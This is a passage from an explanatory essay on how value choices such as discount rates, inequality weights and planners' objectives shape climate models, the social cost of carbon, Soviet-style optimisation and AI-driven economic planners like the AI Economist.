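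A program then compares possible paths of investment and emission cuts, stretching centuries ahead, and keeps the path with the highest value of

W = Σ Lₜ · u(cₜ) / (1 + δ)ᵗ

where Lₜ is the population in year t, cₜ is average consumption per person, and u converts consumption into well-being. The Greek letter δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly percentage by which well-being counts for less simply because it comes later. The function u has the same form as Atkinson's family of welfare functions, with the parameter η (eta) in place of γ. Because it applies to consumption instead of well-being, η mixes inequality aversion with the ordinary claim that an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one.

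"Optimal" in DICE means only that no other path scores higher on this formula. The formula also uses averages, so inequality within a generation doesn't affect the score.

In 2015, governments agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C. Nordhaus's optimal path reaches 3.5°C by 2100. Much of this gap comes not from a misunderstanding of the climate but from two parameters: δ, the rate at which the model discounts future welfare, and η, which sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

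### Stern against Nordhaus

Economists usually discuss these parameters through the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future costs and benefits against present ones. Suppose consumption grows at a rate g. After t years people are richer by a factor of e^(gt), so an extra pound adds only e^(−ηgt) times as much to their well-being as it adds to ours. The model shrinks that well-being again, by about e^(−δt), because it comes later. Multiplying the two gives e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which is the effect of a yearly discount rate of

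r = δ + ηg

This is the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the theory behind it in 1928. It contains two separate reasons to discount. One is impatience, and the other is that our descendants will probably be richer than we are, so a given sum will matter less to them.

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern reviewed climate policy for the British government and called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus objected that this conclusion depended on a very low discount rate. The table applies the Ramsey rule to the values usually attributed to each at the time, then repeats the calculation with their growth forecasts swapped. The last column gives the present value of a million dollars of damage occurring 100 years from now.

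| Values and growth forecast | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |
| Stern's values, Nordhaus's growth | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $125,000 |
| Nordhaus's values, Stern's growth | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18,000 |

At Stern's discount rate, it is worth spending up to $249,000 today to prevent the damage, compared with only $4,700 at Nordhaus's. Some of this difference is factual, because the two men forecast different rates of growth. But even if both had expected 2% growth, their different values would still have made Stern's figure more than 25 times Nordhaus's.

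Stern's discount rate is well established, but Nordhaus's depends on the version of his model and the period. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) also gives 1.4% for Stern, but puts Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5%. Nordhaus later lowered η to 1.45, which with 2% growth gives 4.4%. Even at 4.5%, the damage is worth about $12,000 today, a twentieth of its value at Stern's rate.

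Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to care less about people because they live later. Stern agreed, and set δ at 0.1% a year only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, which implies an almost 10% chance of extinction over a century. With Nordhaus's 1.5%, the well-being of someone living in 100 years counts 77% less than ours, which is hard to justify to that person. The best argument for discounting is that strict equality may demand too much of people alive now. If future generations are very numerous and investment pays well, a planner who gives everyone equal weight may require us to save a very large share of our income for descendants who will be richer anyway.

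Raising the other parameter, η, gives more weight to the poor. If growth continues, people alive today will be poorer than their descendants, so a strict egalitarian may want to spend less on protecting the future than a mild one would. If climate change makes our descendants poorer than us, g is negative and the strict egalitarian should want to spend more. A single global average also hides the possibility that the people worst hit in 2100 will be poorer than most Europeans are today, even if the world as a whole is much richer.

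### Rerunning the model with other people's values

Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 economists who had published on discounting. The economists recommended long-term discount rates from 0 to 10%, with a median of 2%. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. They agreed more about which discount rates were acceptable. More than three-quarters accepted a rate of 2%, and 92% accepted some rate between 1% and 3%.

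In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to 29 philosophers who had written on the subject. Nearly half declined to give any numbers. Among those who gave them, the median rate was 2.4%, and all but one could accept 2%. The journal version (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman 2023) has a more cautious title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. Many philosophers rejected the whole practice of adding up discounted well-being, whereas economists mostly wanted to refine it. Sunstein described this kind of agreement, in which people accept a decision without sharing the reasons for it. The agreement is encouraging for policy, but it doesn't show that the experts have found the true rate.

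In 2020, Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues entered 173 of the economists' answers into DICE (*Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*). They also updated the model's science in stages, which shows how much each kind of change matters.

| Version of DICE | Nordhaus's values | Median expert path | Median expert view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5°C | 3.0°C | 2.4°C |
| All updates | 2.0°C | 1.8°C | 1.4°C |

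In the original model, changing only Nordhaus's ethical values lowers optimal warming in 2100 by 0.5 or 1.1°C, depending on the values chosen. Updating the model while keeping his values lowers it by 1.5°C. Better modelling of carbon and heat accounts for about 0.5°C of this, and higher estimates of economic damage for another 0.8°C. This counts against the view that the dispute over climate policy is purely ethical, because someone who shares all of Nordhaus's values can now favour a 2°C limit.

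The updates aren't purely scientific, though. One assumes that the world will cut other greenhouse gases, such as methane, by about as much as the Paris targets require, which is a forecast about politics. Damage estimates involve value judgements because they have to put a price on things that nobody sells.

The two expert columns use the same 173 answers. For the "median expert path", Hänsel and colleagues ran the model once for each expert and took the middle result. For the "median expert view", they ran it once, using the middle answer for δ and the middle answer for η. Both methods have some support in the theory of voting. In the updated model, the median expert path gives 1.8°C and a price of $101 for a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, while the median expert view gives 1.4°C and $208. A government that decided to follow the experts would still have to choose how to combine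 their answers, and that choice could double its carbon tax. It would also have to explain why only people who publish on discounting were consulted.

Optimal warming in the updated model ranged from 1.2 to 2.2°C across the middle two-thirds of the experts. Hänsel and colleagues stress that this range doesn't measure uncertainty about the climate. Every run used the same climate assumptions, so a better forecast would shift the whole range without necessarily narrowing it. The experts' disagreement matters less for some decisions than for others. The values of about three-quarters of the experts led to warming below 2°C, but those of only a third led to less than 1.5°C. A politician defending the 2°C target could therefore say that most of the experts' ethical views support it.

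### Whether markets reveal the right rate

Nordhaus replied to Stern that the discount rate should be based on market returns rather than philosophical argument. People already trade present consumption against future consumption when they save and invest, and the return on capital reflects the rate at which they do so. If ordinary investments earn 5.5% a year, a climate project that earns 1.4% is a bad way to help the future, because the same money invested elsewhere would leave our descendants much richer. On this view, the planner should choose δ and η so that the discount rate given by the Ramsey rule matches market returns.

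This is a serious argument, and the part about alternative investments holds even if δ is zero. Its practical weakness is that the future is better off only if someone invests the money and leaves it untouched for a century. If people spend it instead, our descendants get neither the money nor the climate protection it could have bought. The Kaldor–Hicks test has the same flaw, because it counts compensation that nobody has to pay.

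Market returns also can't identify both parameters, because they give one equation with two unknowns. With 2% growth, a return of 5.5% fits δ = 1.5% and η = 2 as well as it fits δ = 0.1% and η = 2.7. If growth stopped, the first pair would give a discount rate of 1.5% and the second a rate of 0.1%. So two planners whose parameters both fit today's market returns could disagree about how much to discount a poor future, which is where climate policy may matter most.

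It is also unclear whose preferences a market rate reveals. Hepburn (2007), in *The economics and ethics of Stern discounting*, notes that markets combine the private, mostly short-term decisions of people alive now, and that future generations don't trade in them. Hepburn accepts that returns matter as a measure of what a project costs, but warns against treating "revealed preference" as "revealed ethics". *Discounting Nordhaus* makes a sharper objection, based on a theory of growth in which the Ramsey equation describes how the owners of capital save. In that theory, setting the parameters from market returns gives the planner the preferences of capitalists, because people who save nothing have no influence on the rate.

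There are also many market rates. Government bonds usually pay much less than shares, and an economist has to decide which one an investment in a stable climate resembles. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, doubted Stern's very low rate but thought economists were far less sure than they seemed about which interest rate to use. Even two ordinary-looking rates can give very different results. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, calculated that a million dollars in 100 years is worth about $52,000 today at 3% and $3,000 at 6%.

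### Nature as a weight or a limit

Nordhaus's argument about alternative investments and the formula in DICE both assume that extra wealth can make up for a damaged climate. If 3°C of warming costs 2.1% of output, it does about as much harm as losing one year of growth at 2%. If it costs 6.7%, the estimate that Hänsel and colleagues prefer, the harm equals losing about three and a half years of growth. On either estimate, a growing world economy soon recovers the loss.

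Under what economists call weak sustainability, each generation must leave the next at least as much total capital, counting machines, knowledge and nature together. Forests and fisheries count at their estimated value, so a country may run them down if it builds enough schools or power stations to make up the loss. Strong sustainability holds that some parts of nature have no substitute, so a society must keep each of them above a minimum whatever else it gains. The economist Herman Daly's standard example was fishing, where more boats can make up for having fewer fishermen but not for having no fish.

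Weak sustainability therefore treats nature as a weighted aim, while strong sustainability treats it as a constraint, and these approaches have the same drawbacks here as they do for civil liberties. If nature is a weighted aim, a large enough gain in output could justify the extinction of every wild animal that people don't eat or pay to see. If it is a constraint, a society must decide how sure it wants to be of staying within the limit. Hänsel and colleagues point out that staying below 2°C in, for example, 95% of cases would take stricter policies than their central path.

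Some economists weight nature less crudely than standard DICE does. As nature becomes scarcer and goods more plentiful, people should be willing to give up more for a surviving forest, so these economists let nature's price in the model rise. If the price rises steeply enough, the weight behaves almost like a limit on ecological loss. How steeply it should rise is partly a matter of fact, since biologists can say whether a fishery will recover. But it also depends on whether a film of a coral reef is an adequate substitute for the reef, which nobody can measure.

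Governments often treat the Paris target as a constraint and use models only to find the cheapest way to meet it. This avoids pricing the damage from warming, but the target came from negotiations between governments, and the discount rate still determines when to act. At a high rate, the cheapest plan is to wait and remove carbon dioxide from the air later. Hänsel and colleagues found that letting such removal begin in 2050 moved the cost of cleaning up onto future generations.

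### The social cost of carbon

In the United States, these parameters have changed with the president. Federal agencies used the social cost of carbon, which is the discounted value of all future damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, to judge regulations. A rule on power stations that costs $100 for each ton it prevents passes if the social cost of carbon is $190, but fails if it is $51, unless the rule has other benefits.

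| Administration | Dollars per ton in 2020 | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama (adjusted for inflation), and Biden from 2021 | 51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| First Trump administration | About 7 | 3% | United States |
| First Trump administration | About 1 | 7% | United States |
| Biden, from 2023 | 190 | 2% | Worldwide |
| Second Trump administration | None | None | None |

Officials under Trump cut the social cost of carbon from $51 to $1 without new climate science, using the same three economic models. They stopped counting damage outside the United States, which reduced the figure to about a seventh. They also published a version with a discount rate of 7%, which, as Nesje and colleagues note, reduced it to about a seventh again. Whether an American agency should count a flood in Bangladesh depends on whose well-being matters, but there is also a practical argument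 for counting it, because other countries may otherwise ignore damage to Americans.

The rise from $51 to $190 is harder to classify. In 2021 the Biden administration also published a figure of $76, using a discount rate of 2.5%. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency updated the models, which gave $120 at a similar rate. The updated science and economics raised the estimate by a factor of about 1.6, and lowering the rate from 3% to 2% accounts for the rest, a factor of about 2.4. This split is approximate because the newer method lets the rate vary with growth.

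Even the lower rate, 2%, was partly a matter of fact. Officials defended it largely by pointing out that returns on government bonds had fallen since their predecessors settled on 3%. This is essentially Nordhaus's method of reading the rate from markets, and here it supported much stricter climate policy. Officials still had to judge whether to use bond returns or the average return to private capital, which is also market data and was the basis for the 7% rate.

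On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump disbanded the group of officials responsible for the figure and told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider abolishing the figure itself. In May 2025 the White House instructed agencies to stop putting a monetary value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars.

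The federal government said it dropped the social cost of carbon because the estimates were too uncertain and too political. They are both, but an analysis that counts the cost of a regulation and omits the climate damage it prevents values that damage at zero, which no version of DICE supports. States also did not always follow the federal government. New York had earlier raised its own figure from $40 to $125 by lowering its discount rate from 3% to 2%, so the official cost of a ton of carbon dioxide could differ between governments.

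### The car-free city

The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a city asks a computer for the best street plan. Rehak notes that the program would have to balance, among other things, drivers' interests against cyclists' safety and parking spaces against parks. It would also have to weigh the long-term health benefits of cycling against the present convenience of cars, which is a discounting problem.

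Suppose closing the city centre to cars costs residents £100 million in lost time and trade this year, and saves £200 million in ill health 30 years from now. At Stern's discount rate of 1.4%, the saving is worth £132 million today, so the closure is optimal. At Nordhaus's 5.5%, it is worth £40 million, and the closure is not optimal. If an AI system recommends the closure, a shopkeeper can ask what discount rate it used, and the council is back to arguing about whether this year's trade matters more than residents' health in 30 years.

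Rehak concludes that the city's problems would then be as unsolved as they were without AI. That seems too pessimistic, because the calculation shows that the answer changes at a rate of about 2.3%. Residents who favour 3% and residents who favour 6% can stop arguing about the rate, since both should keep the cars. Those who favour 1% still disagree with them, but they now know what the disagreement is about. Rehak has better grounds for doubting that a lack of information is what holds up environmental policy. Hänsel and colleagues observe that most of the experts' values imply carbon prices well above those that even the most ambitious countries charge in most sectors, and when France and Canada introduced or raised carbon taxes in 2018 and 2019, many voters objected to paying them.

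## Planned economies and simulated planners

A climate model such as DICE calculates how much the world should invest and how fast it should cut emissions. Soviet planners had to decide how many ball bearings, bed sheets and brown shoes the country would make, and where to send them. Soviet mathematicians developed much of the optimisation theory that such planners would need, but the state never came close to running the whole economy with it. The mathematicians' work shows what a planner must decide before a computer can help.

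### Kantorovich and the fixed assortment

In the late 1930s the Laboratory of the Plywood Trust, a Soviet state body, asked the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to distribute raw materials to get the most output. According to Econlib, an online economics library, Kantorovich saw this as a problem of maximising a linear function subject to many constraints. A function is linear if each extra unit of a good adds the same amount to the total. Kantorovich's *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1939) also applied the method to farmland, building materials and freight. Mathematicians now call this method linear programming.

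In 1947 George Dantzig developed the same kind of mathematics in the United States while planning for the Air Force. *The Cult of Optimization*, Phil Tinline's essay in The Ideas Letter, describes Dantzig's impatience with leaders who claimed to have considered every alternative when there were astronomically many. Dantzig's algorithm could search them properly if somebody first gave it a precise goal.

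Kantorovich set the goal by fixing an "assortment", the proportions in which to produce the goods. The program then maximises the number of complete sets produced. Suppose a workshop has 120 sheets of plywood and 120 hours of labour. A door takes one sheet and two hours, and a bed takes two sheets and one hour.

| Assortment | Doors | Beds | Sheets left | Hours left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors per bed | 48 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
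| One door per bed | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Two beds per door | 24 | 48 | 0 | 24 |

All three plans are efficient, because in each the workshop could make more of one good only by making less of the other. The manager therefore can't choose between them by mathematics alone. Making 48 doors and 24 beds instead of 40 of each means eight more doors and 16 fewer beds, so a manager who prefers that plan must think a door is worth at least two beds.

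Kantorovich's method also values each resource by the extra output that one more unit would allow, which economists call its shadow price. In the workshop, these values depend on the assortment, although Kantorovich called them "objectively determined". If the manager wants two doors per bed, another sheet of plywood is worth nothing, because the workshop already has 24 to spare. If the manager wants two beds per door, the workshop runs short of plywood, and an extra hour of labour is worth nothing.

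The economist Tjalling Koopmans shared the 1975 Nobel prize with Kantorovich. In *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) pointed out that each noun and adjective in the familiar definition of economics as the study of the "best use of scarce resources" needs a further definition, which must vary with the decision being made.

### Planners' preferences

The statistician Cosma Shalizi examined the fixed assortment in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning. Shalizi says the device has "all the advantages of theft over honest toil". Planners who use it don't have to say how many beds a door is worth, but they still have to choose how many doors to make for each bed. They could instead fix the output and minimise the resources used, but they would then have to decide how much extra plastic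 was worth using to save a ton of cotton.

A private firm can weigh doors against beds by comparing the profit on each. The planners of a whole economy can't do this, because they set the prices themselves. Money is also a claim on things that other people produce, so it makes no sense for an entire economy to maximise its claims on itself. Shalizi concludes that every objective function contains what the economist Alec Nove called "planners' preferences".

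This argument applies mainly to a planner who has to serve everybody, and has less force for a single factory. A workshop that makes doors needs a fixed number of hinges per door whatever anyone's values are, and a trust filling an order can produce the assortment its customer specifies. Shalizi accepts that planning works within limited domains, where a firm's pursuit of money gives it a clear and narrow goal.

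A complete plan would list millions of goods, so citizens would probably have to vote on a summary, such as 100,000 new homes and fewer cars, and let officials fill in the rest. Shalizi objects that the details depend on values as much as the summary does. The homes, for example, could be small flats near jobs or family houses an hour away. A dictator would have the same problem, since no one has real preferences about every product in every city.

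An AI system might do better than either, because it could use people's past choices to predict what kind of home each would want. This would help the planner handle the number of decisions, which Shalizi treats as a separate difficulty from disagreement. But the predictions would not settle how to divide the building land between young workers who want flats and families who want houses.

### Market prices as weights

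Even a plan that everyone accepted would disappoint people, because they guess wrongly about what they will want. Planners therefore need a way to find out what is going wrong. Markets provide one when some goods sell and others stay on the shelf, and Shalizi knows of no equally rich and adaptable substitute. Market prices might also seem to solve the problem of choosing an objective, since they come from millions of buyers rather than an official.

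But prices respond only to effective demand, meaning demand backed by money. If a family has £2 left for milk and a café will pay £3 for the same carton, the milk goes to the café, however much the family's children need it. Shalizi calls this "just as much an implicit choice of values" as giving planners an objective function. That choice puts the whims of the rich ahead of the needs of the poor, much as the police patrol went to the rich neighbourhood under the compensation test.

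Shalizi attributes this fault to the combination of market exchange with gross inequality, not to exchange itself, so the remedy would be to give people roughly comparable amounts to spend. With equal incomes, prices would be a much fairer guide to what people want. But the decision whether to equalise incomes comes before any market price and cannot be derived from one.

### Whether computers have answered the old objections

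In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote that planning would be purely a matter of logic if planners had all the relevant information, complete knowledge of the available means and "a given system of preferences". He thought that no single mind could ever have all this for a whole society. Pałka (2020), in *Algorithmic Central Planning*, replies that whether this is possible depends on the state of technology. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the related argument that powerful AI could change where decisions are best made, because it could write down local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and process far more of it.

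The amount of calculation was another obstacle. Soviet industry made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi assumed, generously, that a computer could solve a planning problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in different places as different goods. A thousand locations would multiply the number of variables by a thousand. Under the best guarantee Shalizi knew of, computing time grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5, so the calculation would take about 30 billion times as long, or a thousand years.

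In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose running time grows roughly as the problem's size to the power 2.4. With Shalizi's other assumptions unchanged, it would cut Shalizi's estimate from a thousand years to about six months. Nobody would use the method for a real plan, because it relies on ways of multiplying matrices that are faster only for absurdly large matrices, but it shows that the limits of computing in 2012 were a poor basis for predicting what planners could never do. Shalizi also mentions a harder mathematical problem. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk has a large fixed cost however few passengers it carries, and no general method can quickly find the best plan when there are many such fixed costs.

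Planners also depend on what people tell them. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took crops based on those reports, and more than 30 million people starved. Sensors and satellites would make harvests harder to exaggerate today.

AI may well give planners much better information and faster calculation. But Hayek's other condition is that the planner has a single system of preferences, and a computer that recorded everybody's preferences perfectly would have millions. Pałka also points out that if planning became more efficient than markets, people who now favour markets because they are both freer and more efficient would have to decide whether they cared more about freedom or efficiency. Pałka suspects that many would give up some freedom for convenience, perhaps without consciously deciding to.

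### AI in a bureaucracy

Shalizi returned to the subject with the political scientist Henry Farrell in *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), which argues against the idea that advanced AI could replace bureaucracy wholesale. People who hope for this tend to think of a bureaucracy as a machine for carrying out orders from the top, which works badly because officials lower down are lazy, slow or disobedient. On this view, an obedient AI would fix most of its problems.

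Farrell and Shalizi think this misses another source of frustration. A bureaucracy faces many demands that have no common measure, and a design that meets one of them well may be much worse at meeting others. A benefits office that checks every claim will prevent fraud but keep hungry people waiting. Following the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon, they say that no best design exists, so people who build such institutions have to "satisfice", or settle for something good enough on several counts. They expect AI to solve some of a bureaucracy's problems, worsen others and create new ones, while the political work of mediating between goals remains.

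Farrell and Shalizi use the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago to show how a technical system can hide a conflict. The trade sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load, which benefited honest buyers and sellers. But the owners of the grain elevators could mix just enough good wheat into poor wheat to sell the whole lot at a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated and had trouble explaining how. An AI system also works from simplified summaries, and Farrell and Shalizi fear that the people it harms may find it even harder to say what has gone wrong.

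This argument rests on history and theory, and it doesn't measure how much of a bureaucracy's trouble comes from conflicting goals and how much from ordinary incompetence. AI could achieve a great deal where incompetence is the main cause, but it would still matter whose instructions the system carries out. Farrell's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026) contrasts two groups of reformers who both want a more responsive government. Those behind DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project in the second Trump administration, thought officials should respond to the leader. Other reformers want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public. Both groups could buy the same software, and Farrell notes that a tool for removing disobedient officials would also suit the Chinese Communist Party.

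### The AI Economist

Researchers can study an artificial planner by giving it a small simulated economy to run. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. In its simulation, four or ten agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house earns the least skilled builder 10 coins and the most skilled at most 30. Coins raise an agent's utility, though each extra coin adds less than the one before, and work lowers it. Each run lasts ten tax years. A planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every year and shares the revenue equally among the agents at the end.

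The agents and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The agents look for the most rewarding way to work under the current taxes, while the planner looks for the taxes that most improve social welfare once the agents have adapted. Training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem that the other is trying to solve. If high taxes arrive too early, the agents learn that work brings too little reward and stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the penalty for labour and then the taxes. They also kept the tax rates highly random at first, so that the agents would learn to cope with many schedules before the planner began to improve its own.

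The AI Economist first tested the method in a simple economy where the planner and the agents each make one decision. The economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best tax rates in such a case, and the AI planner found almost the same rates. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anybody else's income, but in the larger economy it does. When the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, the best builder bought less wood and stone, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although their incomes were far below that bracket. High earners also learned to shift income between years to reduce their tax. Such effects are hard to derive with a formula, and finding them is an achievement of the simulation.

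The planner had one of two objectives. One is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities,

W = ω₁u₁ + … + ωₙuₙ, with ωᵢ proportional to 1/Cᵢ

where uᵢ is agent i's utility, Cᵢ is the number of coins it holds and ωᵢ is its weight. The other multiplies equality by productivity,

W = (1 − G·n/(n − 1)) · (C₁ + … + Cₙ)

where G is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everybody has the same to nearly 1 when one agent has everything. The factor n/(n − 1) adjusts for the small number of agents. In the layout that Zheng and colleagues studied most closely, the AI planner beat the Saez formula by at least these amounts:

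| Agents | Weighted sum | Equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

Zheng and colleagues also tested a version of the US federal income tax. The Saez taxes always scored higher than the US taxes on the weighted sum, but the US taxes often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. So the choice of objective often determined which of these two older systems ranked higher.

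The learned taxes also depended on the objective, at least in the larger group. The planner learned similar tax schedules under both objectives with four agents, but with ten the schedules diverged, and taxes were lower overall when it maximised equality times productivity. Zheng and colleagues found a median distance between pairs of schedules of 0.15 for repeated runs of the same setting and 0.57 for runs of different settings. The larger figure does not isolate the effect of changing the objective, because the 12 settings combine two objectives with six scenarios that differ in the map, the number of agents or where the skilled agents start.

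### What the two objectives reward

Zheng and colleagues call the weighted sum "utilitarian", but an ordinary utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Here an agent with 100 coins has ten times the weight of an agent with 1,000, and an extra coin also does more for the poorer agent. In the town with three policies, the plain sum favours Growth. If each group's weight is instead inversely proportional to its well-being and the weights add up to 1, Growth scores 22.2, Ecology 34.6 and Liberty 35.7. This weighting ranks the policies exactly as Atkinson's function does with an inequality aversion of 2.

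The score, equality times productivity, equals the total number of coins minus 1/(n − 1) times the sum of the gaps in coins between every pair of agents, where n is the number of agents. Suppose one of four agents gets an extra coin and the order from poorest to richest stays the same. The score rises by 2 if the coin goes to the poorest agent, by 4/3 if it goes to the next, by 2/3 if it goes to the one after that, and by nothing if it goes to the richest. The planner's objective therefore gives no weight to the richest agent's gains. The score also leaves out effort, so an agent who works twice as long for the same coins counts as no worse off.

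Both objectives favour the poor, so someone who doesn't share that priority could accept every fact in the simulation and still reject its taxes. Of the tax systems compared, having no taxes always produced the most coins and the least equality. A planner maximising only total output would choose it over the AI's schedule. The percentages in the table show how well the program raised a score that the designers chose.

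Zheng and colleagues list the freedom to choose any policy objective as an advantage of their framework. They say that their results are not ready for real-world use, and warn that somebody could manipulate a larger version to increase inequality and hide that decision behind an AI system's results.

### Newer simulated planners

Later work has made the simulated citizens more realistic. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues replaced the agents with language models that play workers, whose incomes and backgrounds were drawn from US census statistics. Another language model proposed the tax rates, and it also improved on Saez's rates by the measure of welfare it was told to raise. More realistic citizens should improve predictions of how people respond to a tax, but the planner must still be given a measure of welfare before it can start.

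*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, a benchmark from June 2026, addresses the older argument about planning itself using artificial economies with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. In each, a central planner competes with a market and with a "meta-market", which has smoother prices and larger reserves against shocks. The planner receives demand data with some error, calculates what every sector needs from the others and gives priority to essential goods. A separate program adds up eleven kinds of loss for each system, so lower totals are better.

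| Economies | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten for training | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Five for testing | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The benchmark draws 25 sets of weights at random instead of choosing one, and the planner beat the meta-market under every set in all 15 economies. It won again in 100 further economies with 100 sets of weights. This approach deserves to be taken seriously because, if one system won whatever the weights, people who disagreed about corruption and pollution could still agree on the system without settling their argument.

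But a random sample of weights can't show that the planner is at least as good as the market under every possible set of weights. Because the total is a weighted sum, that would require the planner to do at least as well on each of the eleven losses. If it did worse on even one, someone who cared about almost nothing else would prefer the market. A sample of 25 could easily miss that person's weights, particularly as the program raises low weights on essential needs and rights before using them.

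The comparison also favoured the planner, as the paper explains. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, and in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors got no firm. No firm could enter an empty sector later, whereas the planner supplied all of them. The program fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero, so giving rights more weight could not count against it. It also required the planner to meet at least 94% of essential demand whenever capacity allowed, which directly reduces one of the losses in the score. In a simulated fuel crisis the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet and the market 78%, but the market had no rationing or emergency purchasing of the kind that real market economies use. The result is stronger evidence about the value of an essential-goods rule than about central planning.

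### Adding up different kinds of loss

The paper's objection to the eleven-part total is that its parts have arbitrary scales. A loss that ranges from 0 to 1 will usually affect the total more than one that barely varies, even if both have the same weight. Changing the units can have the same effect. For example, if a city compares two plans for its social services and gives equal weight to unmet need and administrative cost, changing the units of either can change how much it affects the total.

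| Plan | Share of need unmet | Cost per resident | Total, cost in hundreds of pounds | Total, cost in thousands of pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 0.10 | £40 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Thorough | 0.02 | £100 | 1.02 | 0.12 |

The lean plan has the lower loss when costs are in hundreds of pounds, but the thorough plan does when they are in thousands, even though the city is the same and the weights are "equal" both times. The usual fix is to rescale every loss to run from 0 to 1, as relative utilitarianism does with well-being. This removes the effect of the units, but adding an option that nobody wants can still change the ranking.

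A better approach is to report the weights at which the choice changes, as with the discount rate for the car-free city. The thorough plan costs £60 more per resident and reduces unmet need by eight percentage points, so the city should choose it if meeting another percentage point of need is worth more than £7.50 per resident. Councillors can argue about that figure, and it doesn't depend on the choice of units. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* recommends a similar map for its own results, showing the sets of weights under which each system wins. It also suggests asking the public to deliberate about the weights.

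### What a simulation can settle

A map like this is probably the most useful thing a simulated planner can give a government. It can show that a bitter dispute depends on a range of weights that hardly anyone holds. Facts can also change the map. Zheng and colleagues found that a tax on the best builder lowered the income of the poorest agents, which gave anyone who cared about the poor a reason to reconsider that tax.

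A simulation can give people reasons to drop an objective. Someone who liked the idea of maximising equality times productivity might change their mind on learning that the richest person's gains count for nothing. But another person might accept that consequence, and running the simulation for longer wouldn't show which of them was right. A planner could be trained to win the votes of the people it governs, so that its objective came from them, but somebody would still have to decide who can vote and how to count the ballots.

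Some socialists now propose using planning software in roughly this way. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* describes a model by Benanav in which councils of workers, consumers, community representatives and experts coordinate the economy. A public data system would project the combined effects of decarbonising at a given pace, building a given number of homes and shortening the working week by a given amount, and the councils would then choose. This makes good use of a computer's ability to predict and leaves the weights to people who have to defend them in public.

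It also gives considerable power to whoever builds the data system, because they decide what to measure, as with Rehak's air-pollution sensors. If the system tracks homes, emissions and working hours but not loneliness, the councils will see how many fewer homes would be built with a shorter working week, but not how many more people would have company.

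## Voting experiments and surveys that take the objective from the public

Benanav's councils would argue about the weights in person, so only the people who attend could take part. An AI system could instead learn the weights from the votes or survey answers of a whole population. The public would then supply the objective, so the designer would seem to impose nothing.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the designer of a system that takes its objective from the public still has to choose whose views count, how to find out what those people think, and how to combine their views into one. Baum calls these choices standing, measurement and aggregation.

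Baum uses a self-driving car to illustrate standing, the question of whose preferences count. If the car learns how to drive from its passengers, it may go fast to get them there sooner and use more energy, which is worse for everyone else. People outside the car would have no say even if the system recorded the passengers' preferences perfectly. Children are a harder case. Elections exclude them, though their parents may speak for them, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Future generations can't answer a survey. Living people tend to care less about the distant future than the present, so a system that learns only from them will probably discount the future too.

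Baum argues that any procedure for deciding who should count, including leaving it to the AI, has to start with some group of people. American women, for example, got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Similarly, an AI that surveyed people about who should count would first need a group to survey.

Baum also points out that two common reasons for consulting the public conflict. One is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them. The other is that crowds choose better than individuals. The second reason requires a standard for "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, because otherwise it means only that the crowd approves of its own views. A designer who has such a standard already has an objective before consulting the public.

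### A rule trained to win votes

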